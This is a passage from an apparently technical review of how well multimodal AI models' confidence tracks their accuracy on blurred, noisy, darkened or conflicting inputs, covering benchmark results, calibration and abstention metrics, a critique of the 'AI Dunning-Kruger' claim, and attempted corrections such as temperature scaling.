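| VideoLLaMA2 | 91.0% to 68.2% | 93.2% to 83.1% | 4.4 |
| Uni-MoE-2 | 88.6% to 63.4% | 91.8% to 79.0% | 5.1 |

GPT-4o-mini cannot process sound in this form, so it received a written description of each recording from a related model.

A perfectly calibrated model would score 10 in the last column. No model comes close, but they differ widely. Gemini 2.5 was the most accurate and adjusted its confidence least. Its wrong answers must have averaged at least 95% confidence with two channels replaced, compared with at least 91% on intact inputs. Its calibration shift grew so much because confident errors became more common, not because it became more confident.

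The models were overconfident at nearly every level of confidence. When Al Nazi and colleagues pooled all eight versions of the questions, seven models had an ECE within about 0.1 points of the difference between their mean confidence and accuracy. ECE would have exceeded that difference by more if the models had been substantially underconfident at some levels. Gemini 2.5's reported ECE was about 0.7 points below the difference, which should not happen when both are calculated from the same answers, so its two figures probably cover slightly different sets.

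The results with two replaced channels are hard to interpret because the replacements are drawn independently, so the three channels might show a guitar, play thunder and describe a dog. Nothing in the question indicates which of the three it is about. Annotators asked to pick the option with the most support nearly always picked the original answer, presumably because the options rarely included one that fitted a replacement. The answer is therefore clear only to someone who compares the options with all three channels.

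A test without answer options supports this reading. Al Nazi and colleagues had the two Qwen3-Omni models answer in their own words, and other language models marked the answers. Accuracy was about 66% on intact inputs and about 6% with two channels replaced. When the options were available, accuracy with two channels replaced was about 66%. The researchers conclude that the options help the models a great deal. But without options, a question about one of three unrelated subjects may have no single right answer, so the 6% is weak evidence of how well the models understood what they saw and heard.

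This means the result may not apply to blur or noise, which weaken the evidence without suggesting a different answer. The high confidence in the multiple-choice test was still unjustified, since the models had the options and got more than a third of the answers wrong.

### Abstaining when no answer fits

With all three channels replaced, none of the evidence supports the original answer, and annotators abstained in about 98% of cases. Accuracy in this condition is therefore nearly equal to a model's abstention rate. It can rise when the last channel is replaced, as GPT-4o-mini's did, from 61.2% to 70.6%.

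Mean confidence can mislead here because it includes confidence in decisions to abstain, which is justified when the model really cannot tell. But Gemini 2.5 had a mean confidence of 96.9% and was right only 60.0% of the time. Even if it was 100% confident in every right response, its confidence in the wrong ones must have averaged at least 92%.

To summarise when models abstain, Al Nazi and colleagues define an abstention calibration error (ACE). It compares each model's abstention rate with that of the annotators when zero, one, two and three channels are replaced, and averages the four differences:

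ACE = ¼ Σₖ |model's abstention rate − annotators' abstention rate|

Here k is the number of replaced channels, from 0 to 3. The rates on the AI-generated set were:

| | Intact | One replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 97.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 20.0% | 59.6% | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5% | 18.2% | 43.8% | 81.4% | 21.1 |
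| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 12.0% | 25.9% | 44.3% | 23.8 |
| Phi-4 | 2.4% | 4.6% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 23.8 |

Every model abstained more often as more channels were replaced, so the conflict affected their behaviour. But they abstained too often with two channels replaced and too rarely with three. Gemini 2.0 came closest to the annotators when no answer fitted, but it also abstained on 44% of the questions that still had a fitting answer.

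ACE does not reflect these differences. Phi-4 and VITA-1.5 have the same score, although VITA-1.5 abstained more than twice as often when it should have. Their score is barely better than the 24.7 a model would get by never abstaining. ACE also compares only overall abstention rates, so a model could match the annotators' rate while abstaining on the wrong questions.

Refusals may also have improved some scores in the study by Borszukovszki and colleagues, which excluded refused questions from both accuracy and ECE. Suppose a model would answer 22 of 36 questions correctly, stating 90% confidence on each. Its accuracy would be 61% and its calibration shift +29 points. If it refused 10 of the 14 questions it would have missed, its accuracy on the remaining 26 would be 85% and its shift only +5 points, although it still stated 90% confidence.

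On easy questions with blurred images, GPT-4V refused much more often than the other two models and had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). Under noise, all three refused at similar rates but GPT-4V still had the lowest ECE, so refusals can't fully explain its lead. Borszukovszki and colleagues likewise conclude that refusing helped under some kinds of damage but not all.

Models rarely fail to answer when damaged inputs remain readable. Kang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus with two or three damaged channels. Fewer than 2% of the outputs were unusable for any reason, including technical faults, so refusals must have been rarer still. Answering was reasonable because the annotators had kept only images and sounds that people could interpret. But when a model almost always answers, its stated confidence or answer probability is the only warning a user might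 get.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Al Nazi and colleagues repeated their tests with a prompt telling the models to reason step by step before answering. The prompt raised average accuracy from 90.0% to 91.8% on intact inputs and from 61.6% to 65.7% with two channels replaced. With all three replaced, it lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 45.8%, because most of the models became less likely to abstain.

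Confidence rose in most models. In six of the eight, it stayed at or near 100% no matter how many channels were replaced, and both Qwen3-Omni models averaged 100.0% in every condition. VITA-1.5 was the clear exception, with confidence falling from 93.1% to 84.5% on intact inputs and from 75.5% to 63.8% with all channels replaced.

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning amplifies overconfidence. Whether it did depends on the model, because accuracy also changed. The following calibration shifts are calculated from the published averages and combine all eight versions of the questions.

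| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 | +17.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +23.7 | +19.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +18.6 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | +19.5 | +22.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | +13.8 | +22.2 |
| Uni-MoE-2 | +12.3 | +23.7 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | +15.2 | +28.3 |
| Phi-4 | +20.1 | +35.7 |

Overconfidence grew in five models and shrank in three. Confidence was the probability of the chosen answer letter, calculated over only the option letters for the five models and over all tokens for the three. The difference may therefore come from the models or from how their confidence was measured.

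The reported ECE figures mostly show the same pattern, but some of those for the step-by-step tests are unreliable. VideoLLaMA2's ECE is 18.4 points, well below its calibration shift of 28.3, so the ECE probably excludes some answers.

GPT-4o-mini became less overconfident overall but more overconfident in the most important case, when three channels were replaced. Its calibration shift in that case rose from +25.2 to +54.9 because it abstained on only 42% of the questions instead of 70%. With two channels replaced, the shift fell from +34.9 to +23.2 because its accuracy improved. Its ACE still improved slightly, from 19.5 to 18.4, because it also abstained less often on questions that had an answer.

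Reasoning also made confidence less useful for finding errors in some models. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the area under the risk-coverage curve is about equal to the overall error rate. When Qwen3-Omni Instruct answered directly, its area was 8.5%, far below its error rate of 25.1%, so its confidence separated many right answers from wrong ones even though it was too high. With step-by-step reasoning, the area was 21.0% and the error rate was 22.2%, so deferring the least confident answers to a person would have worked little better than deferring answers at random.

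The loss did not occur in every case. With reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's area was 9.8%, about half its error rate of 20.2%. These figures pool intact and altered inputs, and some of the separation comes from distinguishing the two, so it may be weaker for a user whose inputs are all in the same condition.

The values near 100% may occur because the model's reasoning already contains an answer by the time the model writes the letter. If so, the letter's probability reflects how closely the final answer follows from the reasoning and is a poor measure of whether the reasoning is right. Researchers who want a useful confidence estimate from such a model would then need to sample the whole chain of reasoning several times or ask the model for its confidence separately.

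### How far confidence should fall in newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy on damaged inputs, so their confidence still needs to fall. Kang and colleagues tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are both more recent than any model in OMD-Bench. Deleting words from the text at the highest severity lowered every model's accuracy by 9 to 14 points. Visual noise lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points for the six proprietary models and 11.3 points for the eight open ones.

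A higher starting accuracy did not bring more resistance to noise.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under heavy noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 73.6% | 10.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 67.8% | 13.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.1% | 70.3% | 8.9 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6% | 70.4% | 3.3 points |

A calibrated version of Gemini 3.5 Flash would have to lower its mean confidence by almost 16 points under heavy noise, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus would have to lower it by only 3. The right adjustment also depends on the type of damage. Lower resolution and defocus blur reduce accuracy by 2 points or less for most of the models, even at the highest severity. A system that subtracted the same amount of confidence for every visibly poor image would be underconfident in many of its answers.

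Adding up the losses from separate kinds of damage doesn't predict the loss from combining them either. At the highest severity, Gemini 3 Flash lost 13.6 points when words were deleted and 13.2 when visual noise was added. Those losses sum to about 27 points, but the model lost 9.5 with both kinds of damage together, less than with either alone.

All four models tested on combined damage, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better with both noise and deleted words than with deleted words alone. It is hard to see why adding noise would help a model that is missing words. One possible explanation is that the averages cover different questions, since Kang and colleagues exclude unreadable outputs and images that annotators rejected. Until researchers compare the conditions on identical questions, these combined results are a poor basis for deciding how much confidence should fall.

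### Where the studies agree

The studies used different models, signals and kinds of damage, so their figures cannot be averaged. Ferdous's photographs and Kim and Moon's predictions belong in the comparison because they cover a case of extreme damage and the newest models.

| Study | Models | Confidence signal | Damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borszukovszki and colleagues | GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision, Claude 3 Opus | Stated confidence | Noise, blur, compression | Confidence fairly stable on easy questions; ECE rose, most clearly on hard ones |
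| Liu and colleagues | 40 models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Vote agreement, converted with entropy | 18 types of damage to medical images | Accuracy fell 5.8 points at level 2; confidence fell less, if at all |
| Al Nazi and colleagues | Eight models, including Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Omni | Answer probability | Two of three channels replaced | Accuracy fell 23 to 31 points; confidence fell 1 to 13 |
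| Ferdous | Qwen2-VL-2B | Stated confidence and answer probability | Severe darkness | Accuracy fell 77 points; the two signals fell 3 and 6 |
| Kang and colleagues | 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash | None in the accuracy tests | Heavy visual noise | Accuracy fell 3 to 16 points |
| Kim and Moon | 27 open models and six proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra | Accuracy predicted before answering | Blur, noise, occlusion, compression, low resolution | Most open models predicted a larger fall under blur than occurred |

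In all four studies that measured confidence in answers, confidence fell too little to match the drop in accuracy. This happened whether researchers asked the model for a percentage, compared its repeated answers or read its token probabilities, so a fault in one of these measures is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Models differ in how much their confidence falls as accuracy falls. Confidence hardly changed in Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2-VL-2B, but it fell by 10 to 13 points in Uni-MoE-2 and VideoLLaMA2 when two channels were replaced. The MedQ-Deg results cannot show how far confidence fell without the size of each model's calibration shift.

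Kim and Moon's results suggest the opposite, but they come from a different task, in which models predict their accuracy across a group of questions. The results don't show whether GPT-6.1 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5.5 would lower its confidence in a particular answer when the image is poor. The newest models in the table with measured confidence in their own answers are from 2025.

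## Checking whether a widening gap shows a failure of self-assessment

A model whose confidence falls too little is overconfident, but Liu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from MedQ-Deg. They describe the widening gap as a failure of metacognition, a system's assessment of its own performance, and write that the model is "unaware" of its declining capability. They call this the AI Dunning-Kruger Effect, after a finding about people that psychologists have disputed for more than twenty years. Some of the objections to that finding also apply to models, and simpler explanations are possible under both of MedQ-Deg's definitions.

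### The definition for a single model

A model meets the first definition if its accuracy is lower at level 2 than on clean images and its calibration shift has not shrunk, meaning that its confidence fell by no more than its accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and its mean confidence from 85% to 66%. Its shift rises from +5 points to +6, so it meets the definition, even though its confidence fell 19 points while its accuracy fell 20. A perfectly calibrated model whose accuracy and confidence both fall from 90% to 60% also meets it, because its shift stays at zero. The definition therefore cannot distinguish a model whose confidence fell almost as much as its accuracy from one whose confidence did not fall at all.

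The ratio of the two falls can:

tracking ratio = fall in mean confidence / fall in accuracy

A ratio of 1 means that confidence fell as much as accuracy, and 0 means that confidence did not change. The model above scores 0.95. In Al Nazi and colleagues' tests with conflicting video, sound and text, Gemini 2.5 scored 0.05 and Uni-MoE-2 scored 0.51.

The ratio should be reported with a 95% interval because it is unstable when accuracy falls only slightly. Suppose the fall from 80% to 60% comes from 500 paired questions, with 130 right answers turning wrong and 30 wrong answers turning right. If the changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval runs from about 0.75 to 1.25. Suppose instead that accuracy falls by only 5.8 points, MedQ-Deg's average at level 2, with 60 answers turning wrong and 31 turning right, and that confidence falls by half as much. The ratio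 is then 0.5, with an interval from about 0.2 to 1.5, so 500 questions are too few to tell whether confidence barely moved or fell more than accuracy did. MedQ-Deg has roughly 10,000 questions at level 2, which would give a much narrower interval.

A badly calibrated model can also have a good ratio. For example, a model whose confidence falls from 95% to 75% while its accuracy falls from 75% to 55% has a ratio of 1, but it is overconfident by 20 points both before and after the drop. The ratio is therefore best reported alongside the calibration shift. The ratio also requires a confidence signal that works as a probability, which MedQ-Deg's vote entropy does not.

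### The definition for several models

The second definition compares two models on the same images, and the effect is present if the less accurate model has the larger calibration shift. Liu and colleagues find this trend under severe degradation, where they describe the shifts of weaker models as "disproportionately higher".

Simple arithmetic can produce the trend, because when models have equal confidence, confidence minus accuracy is largest for the least accurate model. At level 2, accuracy ranged from 39.4% for the smaller version of Show-o2 to 68.6% for the largest InternVL3. If both models had a mean confidence of 85%, their shifts would be +45.6 and +16.4. A line of code that attached "85%" to every model's answers would produce the same shifts.

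A straight line fitted across the models shows how much of the trend is arithmetic:

slope of shift against accuracy = slope of confidence against accuracy − 1

If all models are equally confident, the slope is −1. A slope between −1 and 0 means more accurate models are also more confident, but their confidence rises less than their accuracy. Only a slope steeper than −1 would mean weaker models are more confident than stronger ones, as "disproportionately" suggests. Liu and colleagues do not report this slope.

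The slope calculated from Al Nazi and colleagues' figures for eight models is about −0.1 when two of three channels are replaced. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5, had a shift of +28.0 and the least accurate, VITA-1.5, had +24.4, so weaker models were hardly more overconfident than stronger ones. This is a weak counterexample because it rests on eight models and two different confidence formulas, but the trend is evidently not inevitable.

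Earlier work on language models is inconclusive. *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023) found patterns that resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect in humans but did not establish that models show it. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and reported more overconfidence in weaker models and in rare languages such as COBOL.

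The paper's correlations are poor evidence for that conclusion because they use stated confidence minus relative confidence, not confidence minus accuracy. Relative confidence is a score from 0 to 1 that comes from asking a model which of two questions it is surer about. The difference between stated and relative confidence has a correlation of +0.775 with accuracy, so it grows as accuracy improves, which is the opposite of the claimed effect. The paper also gives identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and for the six models. With six models, a correlation of 0.775 would have a p-value of about 0.07, not the 0.00000002 in the table.

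### The dispute over the human effect

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested people on skills such as logical reasoning and grammar, then asked them how well they had done. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* describes how they split the participants into quarters by test score and compared each quarter's average self-estimate with its average result. The weakest participants greatly overestimated themselves, while the strongest, if anything, underestimated themselves. According to *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, the two groups' self-ratings hardly differed despite their large difference in ability. Kruger and Dunning explained this as a "double burden", a term that *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* also discusses. People who lack a skill make mistakes and also lack the knowledge to notice them.

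In 2002 Krueger and Mueller (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original study) argued that two ordinary causes produce the same chart. One is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be partly luck. Suppose 100 students have the same ability and would each average 50 over many tests. Luck spreads their scores on one test from 35 to 65, and every student correctly estimates their ability at 50. The students who scored 35 then seem to overestimate themselves by 15 points.

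The other cause is the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above average. If everyone claims to be at the 65th percentile, people in the bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th, overestimate themselves by an average of 52.5 points. People in the top quarter, whose true average is the 87.5th, underestimate themselves by an average of only 22.5. The error is larger at the bottom even if everyone is equally able to judge themselves.

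Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also point to the limits of the scale. Someone with a score near zero has almost no room to underestimate it, so errors at the bottom are mostly overestimates. A statistics blog post, *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), notes that critics had published such arguments in leading journals for nearly two decades without much effect on the popular account.

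*The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) proposed two tests that do not sort people into quarters. The first fits a line that predicts self-estimates from measured ability, then checks whether people with low ability are scattered more widely around it. The second checks whether the line bends, as it should if self-estimates follow ability less closely at the bottom. Among 929 people, those at every level of intelligence made about equally large errors in estimating their own. Hiller (2023) disputes what this shows in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*. The study had converted people's comparisons of themselves with others into IQ points on a linear scale, and Hiller argues that a scale based on the normal distribution would probably have been more appropriate.

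Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, answers the regression argument with studies that measure skill separately from the test people are assessing themselves on. In one, economics students estimated their exam results, and the researchers ranked them by their grades in earlier courses, not the exam itself, so that bad luck on the exam could not place a student in the bottom group. The effect was somewhat smaller but still present. He also cites two studies of more than 3,500 people each, in which the best-fitting statistical model was one where poor performers were worse at judging whether their answers were right.

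*Skill and self-knowledge* used the same safeguard, measuring skill on a separate block of trials, and also found that less skilled people overestimated themselves more. But it reached the opposite conclusion about whether poor insight is the cause. Differences in performance accounted for nearly all of the pattern, while differences in self-judgement contributed almost nothing or worked slightly against it.

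### Which objections carry over to models

Regression to the mean does not explain the widening gap within one model if researchers choose the severity levels in advance. In the human studies, bad luck on the test partly determines who counts as unskilled. In MedQ-Deg, radiologists set the levels, so luck does not affect which images count as degraded. Regression to the mean would become a problem again if researchers tested 18 types of damage and reported the gap only for the type with the lowest accuracy.

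Chance can affect comparisons between models, but mainly in small tests. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 60% and a confidence of 60%. If each answers 36 questions, the lowest score will average about 47%, making that model appear overconfident by 13 points. On 10,000 questions, chance changes a model's measured accuracy by only a point or two, far less than the 29 points between the best and worst models at level 2.

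The better-than-average effect has a close counterpart in these models, although nobody asks them to compare themselves with other models. If they all report the same high confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is largest for the least accurate models, just as the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most when 100 people all claim the 65th percentile. Confidence also cannot exceed 100%, so a model's overconfidence cannot exceed its share of wrong answers. This limit helps explain why a gap was small at the start, but not why confidence stayed high when the inputs were degraded.

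The name "Dunning-Kruger" implies the double-burden explanation, which fits degraded images poorly. Kruger and Dunning compared people with different levels of skill, whereas Liu and colleagues compare the same model on clean and degraded images, and streaks in a CT scan don't change the model's medical knowledge. A closer human parallel is the hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on difficult questions and underconfident on easy ones, whatever their skill.

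*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* leaves open whether the pattern in models is purely statistical. It notes that several explanations of the human effect, such as flattering beliefs about oneself or a lack of incentive to be accurate, do not apply directly to models. The double burden might apply. The paper suggests testing this by training models with different methods and checking whether better answers always bring better judgement of those answers, but it did not run that experiment.

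### Checks that separate the explanations

Discrimination at each severity level gives the most direct evidence about self-assessment. Both of the invented models that illustrated the scoring formulas meet the single-model definition, but Model B was less confident in every wrong answer than in any right one. Its confidence is too high, yet it would be odd to describe it as unaware of its mistakes. If error-detection AUROC stays well above 0.5 as images get worse, the problem is the scale of the model's confidence. If AUROC drops to 0.5 while accuracy is still above chance, confidence no longer indicates which answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues report only the calibration shift, so their results cannot distinguish these two cases.

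As a baseline, researchers can randomly shuffle a model's confidences among its answers at one severity level. This leaves mean confidence, accuracy and the calibration shift unchanged, but AUROC falls to about 0.5. The shift therefore can't show whether the model tends to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

Two other shuffles test the two definitions. For a single model, researchers can repeatedly swap the clean and degraded confidences within randomly chosen pairs. If the real fall in confidence is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model responded to the damage, even if it responded too little. Across models, researchers can pair each model's accuracy with the mean confidence of a randomly chosen model. The slope of shift against accuracy then averages −1, and only a steeper slope in the real data would need further explanation.

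Kim and Moon used a related control when they asked models to predict their accuracy on different kinds of task. They replaced each model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves. These scored −0.01 on their measure of model-specific knowledge, compared with +0.12 for the model's own predictions. The interval for the difference, −0.002 to +0.263, just includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the predictions contained self-knowledge. The same swap would work for confidence in single answers. If another model's confidence identifies a model's errors as well as the model's own confidence does, the model's confidence reflects how hard the questions are and is not evidence of self-knowledge. It could still help a user decide which answers to check.

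Splitting the data into independent halves corrects for regression to the mean. Researchers can rank the models by accuracy on one random half of the questions and calculate confidence minus accuracy on the other. All versions of an image have to stay in the same half. The unlucky model that scored 47% would then show an average gap of zero, because its bad luck does not carry over. A gap that remains after the split is real, but it may still come from equal confidence across models. *Skill and self-knowledge* similarly warns that, in people, measuring skill separately does not remove biases that come from noise in the self-estimates.

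Measuring human confidence on the same degraded images would show whether the problem is peculiar to models, but MedQ-Deg does not do this. People are an imperfect standard. Dunning cites a class in which 36 of 95 medical students failed a resuscitation test, and only three of the 36 realised it before they saw a video of themselves. Human confidence would still help to identify misleading images. Dunning reports that overconfidence is greatest when people hold a systematic misconception. For example, some people confidently say that £100 becomes £200 after 20 years at 5% compound interest, because they assume it grows by the same amount each year. The correct answer is £265. An artefact that makes a lesion look like healthy tissue could have the same effect on radiologists and models. If both are confidently wrong about the same scan, the image is deceptive. If the radiologists' confidence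 drops and the model's does not, the model has failed to detect a sign of unreliability that people could see.

An abstention option tests whether a model can act on its uncertainty. MedQ-Deg did not include one, but researchers could ask each question twice, once with a forced choice and once with an added "cannot tell from this image" option. If the model mostly abstains on the questions it gets wrong when forced to choose, its abstentions reflect the damage even if its confidence does not. Al Nazi and colleagues found that as the number of replaced channels rose from none to three, Gemini 2.5's abstention rate rose from 1% to 60% while its mean confidence fell by less than 3 points. The option has to appear with the clean images too, because some models may choose it more often than others regardless of the image.

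### The failure that remains on any reading

Dunning argues that people's misjudgements are real whatever produces them, and the same holds for models. When accuracy falls steeply and confidence hardly moves, users receive many more wrong answers with almost the same confidence as before. In the clearest case, Ferdous's darkened photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell by 77 points, its stated confidence by 2.9 and its answer probability by 5.7, which gives tracking ratios of 0.04 and 0.07. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because the experimenter set the darkness, and equal confidence across models cannot explain it either, because the comparison involves only one model.

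Such a result shows a failure of calibration, but not that the cause resembles the one Kruger and Dunning proposed for people. MedQ-Deg is a milder case, since no model lost more than 8.6 points of accuracy overall. With tracking ratios and AUROC for each of the 40 models, readers could see which models' confidence barely fell when the inputs were degraded and which models' confidence fell nearly as much as their accuracy.

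## Why confidence stays high, and what has been tried to correct it

A tracking ratio measures how far confidence lags behind accuracy but doesn't explain the lag. Researchers have proposed four explanations. A model may answer from the question and its general knowledge instead of the image. It may misread the image and then reason from the misreading as if it were fact. Its training may have rewarded confident answers. Or the answer format may leave it no way to express doubt. More than one explanation can apply to the same model, but each leads to a prediction that an experiment could disprove.

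### Answering from the words alone

A question can suggest an answer even without an image, as the one about the sheep suggested wool. When researchers blank out the image, a model's confidence should stay high if it comes mainly from clues in the question, and fall to about the level of guessing if it comes from the image.

In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics questions with computer-generated figures, and kept the text. The average stated confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model, fell from 93% to 70%. The images therefore had some influence on its confidence, but 70% is far too high for questions that depend on a missing figure. Even with the figures, the model answered only 49% of the questions correctly.

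Removing a mammogram from the input can even raise a model's confidence. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), blanking or removing the image raised the confidence of the medical model MedGemma in its chosen answer from 57 to 95 and lowered its confidence in the correct label to 10 or less. InternVL's confidence rose from 18.5 to 57.6. This may be because the models have a default answer and details in a real scan make them less sure of it.

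High confidence without an image can be justified, because general knowledge can be a good guide. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) tested how well models estimate physical measurements from single photographs. On one of its two sets of photographs, no open model that saw the image beat ChatGPT 5.5 given only the text. A blank-image test therefore has to report accuracy as well as confidence.

Removing an image also changes the kind of input the model receives. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced images with detailed captions, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.088 to 0.254. Giving the model new images generated from the captions partly restored both accuracy and calibration. These images could not recover details that the captions had left out, so lost information cannot be the whole reason for the overconfidence.

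Replacing the original photograph with a clear but unrelated one avoids this problem, because the model still receives an image. If the model gives the same answer, however confidently, the original photograph probably had little effect on it.

Measuring how much a model's answers depend on the image can also help find individual errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) ranks answers by this dependence and looks in the lowest fifth for wrong answers with above-median confidence. A system that checks only low-confidence answers would miss these errors.

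### Misreading the image before reasoning begins

A model that misreads a 3 on a blurred chart as an 8 can do every later step correctly and still get the wrong answer. If it treats the 8 as certain in those steps, its final confidence will reflect only its confidence in the arithmetic. Researchers can test whether this explains the overconfidence by giving the model the same content in a form it reads more reliably. If the model is still just as overconfident, misreading was not the cause.

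Xuan, Zeng and colleagues ran this comparison in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) using IsoBench, which presents the same problem as an image or as text. For example, a mathematical function appears as a graph or as an equation.

| Model | ECE with images | ECE with text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.412 | 0.198 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 0.411 | 0.372 |
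| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |

Most models were much better calibrated with text. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ECE on mathematics fell from 0.353 to 0.008, which fits the misreading explanation well. But on games such as chess, its ECE was still 0.534 with text, so most of its overconfidence there must have another cause.

OpenAI's o3, which can use images within its reasoning, was the exception. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, its accuracy was close to GPT-4.1's (50.0% versus 47.9%), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was about half as large (0.242 versus 0.485). Going back to the image may help a model notice a misreading. However, o4-mini, which can also use images within its reasoning, had an ECE of 0.388 on the same questions, and Xuan and colleagues could not examine how either closed model works.

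To look for misreadings directly, Xiao and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems at random and marked by hand whether each model had perceived the image correctly. Qwen3-VL-4B's visual confidence was high for both correct and incorrect perceptions, as the misreading explanation predicts.

They also sorted the confident errors in a hand-picked set of 1,000 samples by cause. In the largest group, visual hallucination, the model described details that were absent or misperceived. Smaller groups came from faulty reasoning and from relying on prior knowledge over the image. This suggests that misreading the image causes more of these errors than answering from the words alone, but the two are hard to separate. A model that expects wool may describe wool that isn't there, which could count as either hallucination or reliance on prior knowledge.

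The analysis also uses a low threshold for confidence. It counts a wrong answer as overconfident above 0.40 and a right answer as underconfident below 0.50, so an answer with a confidence of 0.45 is a calibration failure whether it is right or wrong. The images were undamaged, and blur or darkness could change the proportions.

### Training that rewards assurance

Developers often train models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this training teaches models to sound sure whether or not they are right. The direct test would be to show the same clean and degraded images to one model before and after preference training. If its confidence fell by the same amount from clean to degraded images both times, preference training would not be the cause.

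The evidence that a habit of assured wording keeps confidence high is so far indirect. Such a habit should affect stated confidence more than answer probability, and on most of Ferdous's damaged photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B's answer probability did separate right from wrong answers much better than its stated confidence did. On the darkest photographs, however, both measures barely fell, so wording alone cannot explain the failure there.

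*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training on specialist medical data may also harm calibration, because the medical model LLaVA-Med had an ECE of 44% while the general model Molmo had 28%. But another medical model, MedVLM-R1, had the lowest ECE in the comparison, at 26%. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of medical training.

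Cui and colleagues attribute the high confidence to rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is right. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence gets the same reward as one given with 30%, so training does not push the model to lower its confidence. This explanation is easier to test than the effect of human preferences, because researchers can change the reward and retrain the model.

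### A choice with no room for doubt

Many benchmarks make the model pick one of four options even when the image is unreadable. If this format causes the overconfidence, adding a "cannot tell" option or allowing free-form answers should remove it.

Models remain overconfident even when they answer open questions or are allowed to decline. Borszukovszki and colleagues used open questions and let models refuse, yet average confidence still exceeded accuracy. In OMD-Bench, Gemini 2.5 could abstain and often did, but its confidence in its remaining wrong answers stayed above 90%. Even a model that must choose an option can report low confidence in it, such as 25%. The forced-choice format can therefore explain why a model answers when it should decline, but not why its confidence is so high.

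### Rescaling confidence with a temperature

For a two-way choice between "right" and "wrong", temperature scaling replaces a confidence c with

c′ = c^(1/T) / (c^(1/T) + (1 − c)^(1/T))

A temperature T above 1 moves confidence towards 0.50, and one below 1 moves it away. With T = 0.5, the formula squares both terms, so a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

This correction nearly closes a 9-point gap between confidence and accuracy when the model is right 99% of the time, but it widens the gap from 68 points to 77 when the model is right 22% of the time.

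Ferdous ran this test on Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence. The model was underconfident on clean photographs, with about 90% confidence and 99% accuracy, so the best temperature for those photographs was 0.50. Ferdous then applied that temperature to all the damaged photographs.

| Photographs (severity level) | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| JPEG compression (3) | 95% | 0.112 | 0.028 |
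| Glare (2) | 93% | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| Motion blur (3) | 93% | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| Reduced resolution (3) | 92% | 0.036 | 0.069 |
| Low light (2) | 92% | 0.039 | 0.067 |
| Glare (3) | 87% | 0.055 | 0.116 |
| Low light (3) | 22% | 0.650 | 0.756 |

Ferdous highlights the failure in severe low light, but ECE rose in five of the 18 damaged conditions. The correction raised confidence from 0.90 to 0.988, so it should help when accuracy is above the midpoint of 94.4% and harm when accuracy is below it. All five failures are below that level. Moderate glare is the only other condition below it, and although ECE did not rise there, the Brier score got slightly worse.

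Ferdous explains that temperature scaling failed because rescaling a nearly constant signal cannot add information. This limits how well confidence can separate correct answers from wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for a different reason: the temperature was fitted on photographs where the model was underconfident, so scaling raised confidence everywhere, including where it was already far too high.

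A temperature fitted to the dark photographs would not have solved the problem either. In the two-way formula, no positive temperature can move a confidence from above 0.50 to below it. A stated confidence of 0.87 could therefore fall only to just over 0.50, still 28 points above the accuracy of 22%. A correction that also subtracts a fixed amount could reach 22%, but the same subtraction would make the model's confidence on clean photographs much too low.

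### Asking in stages

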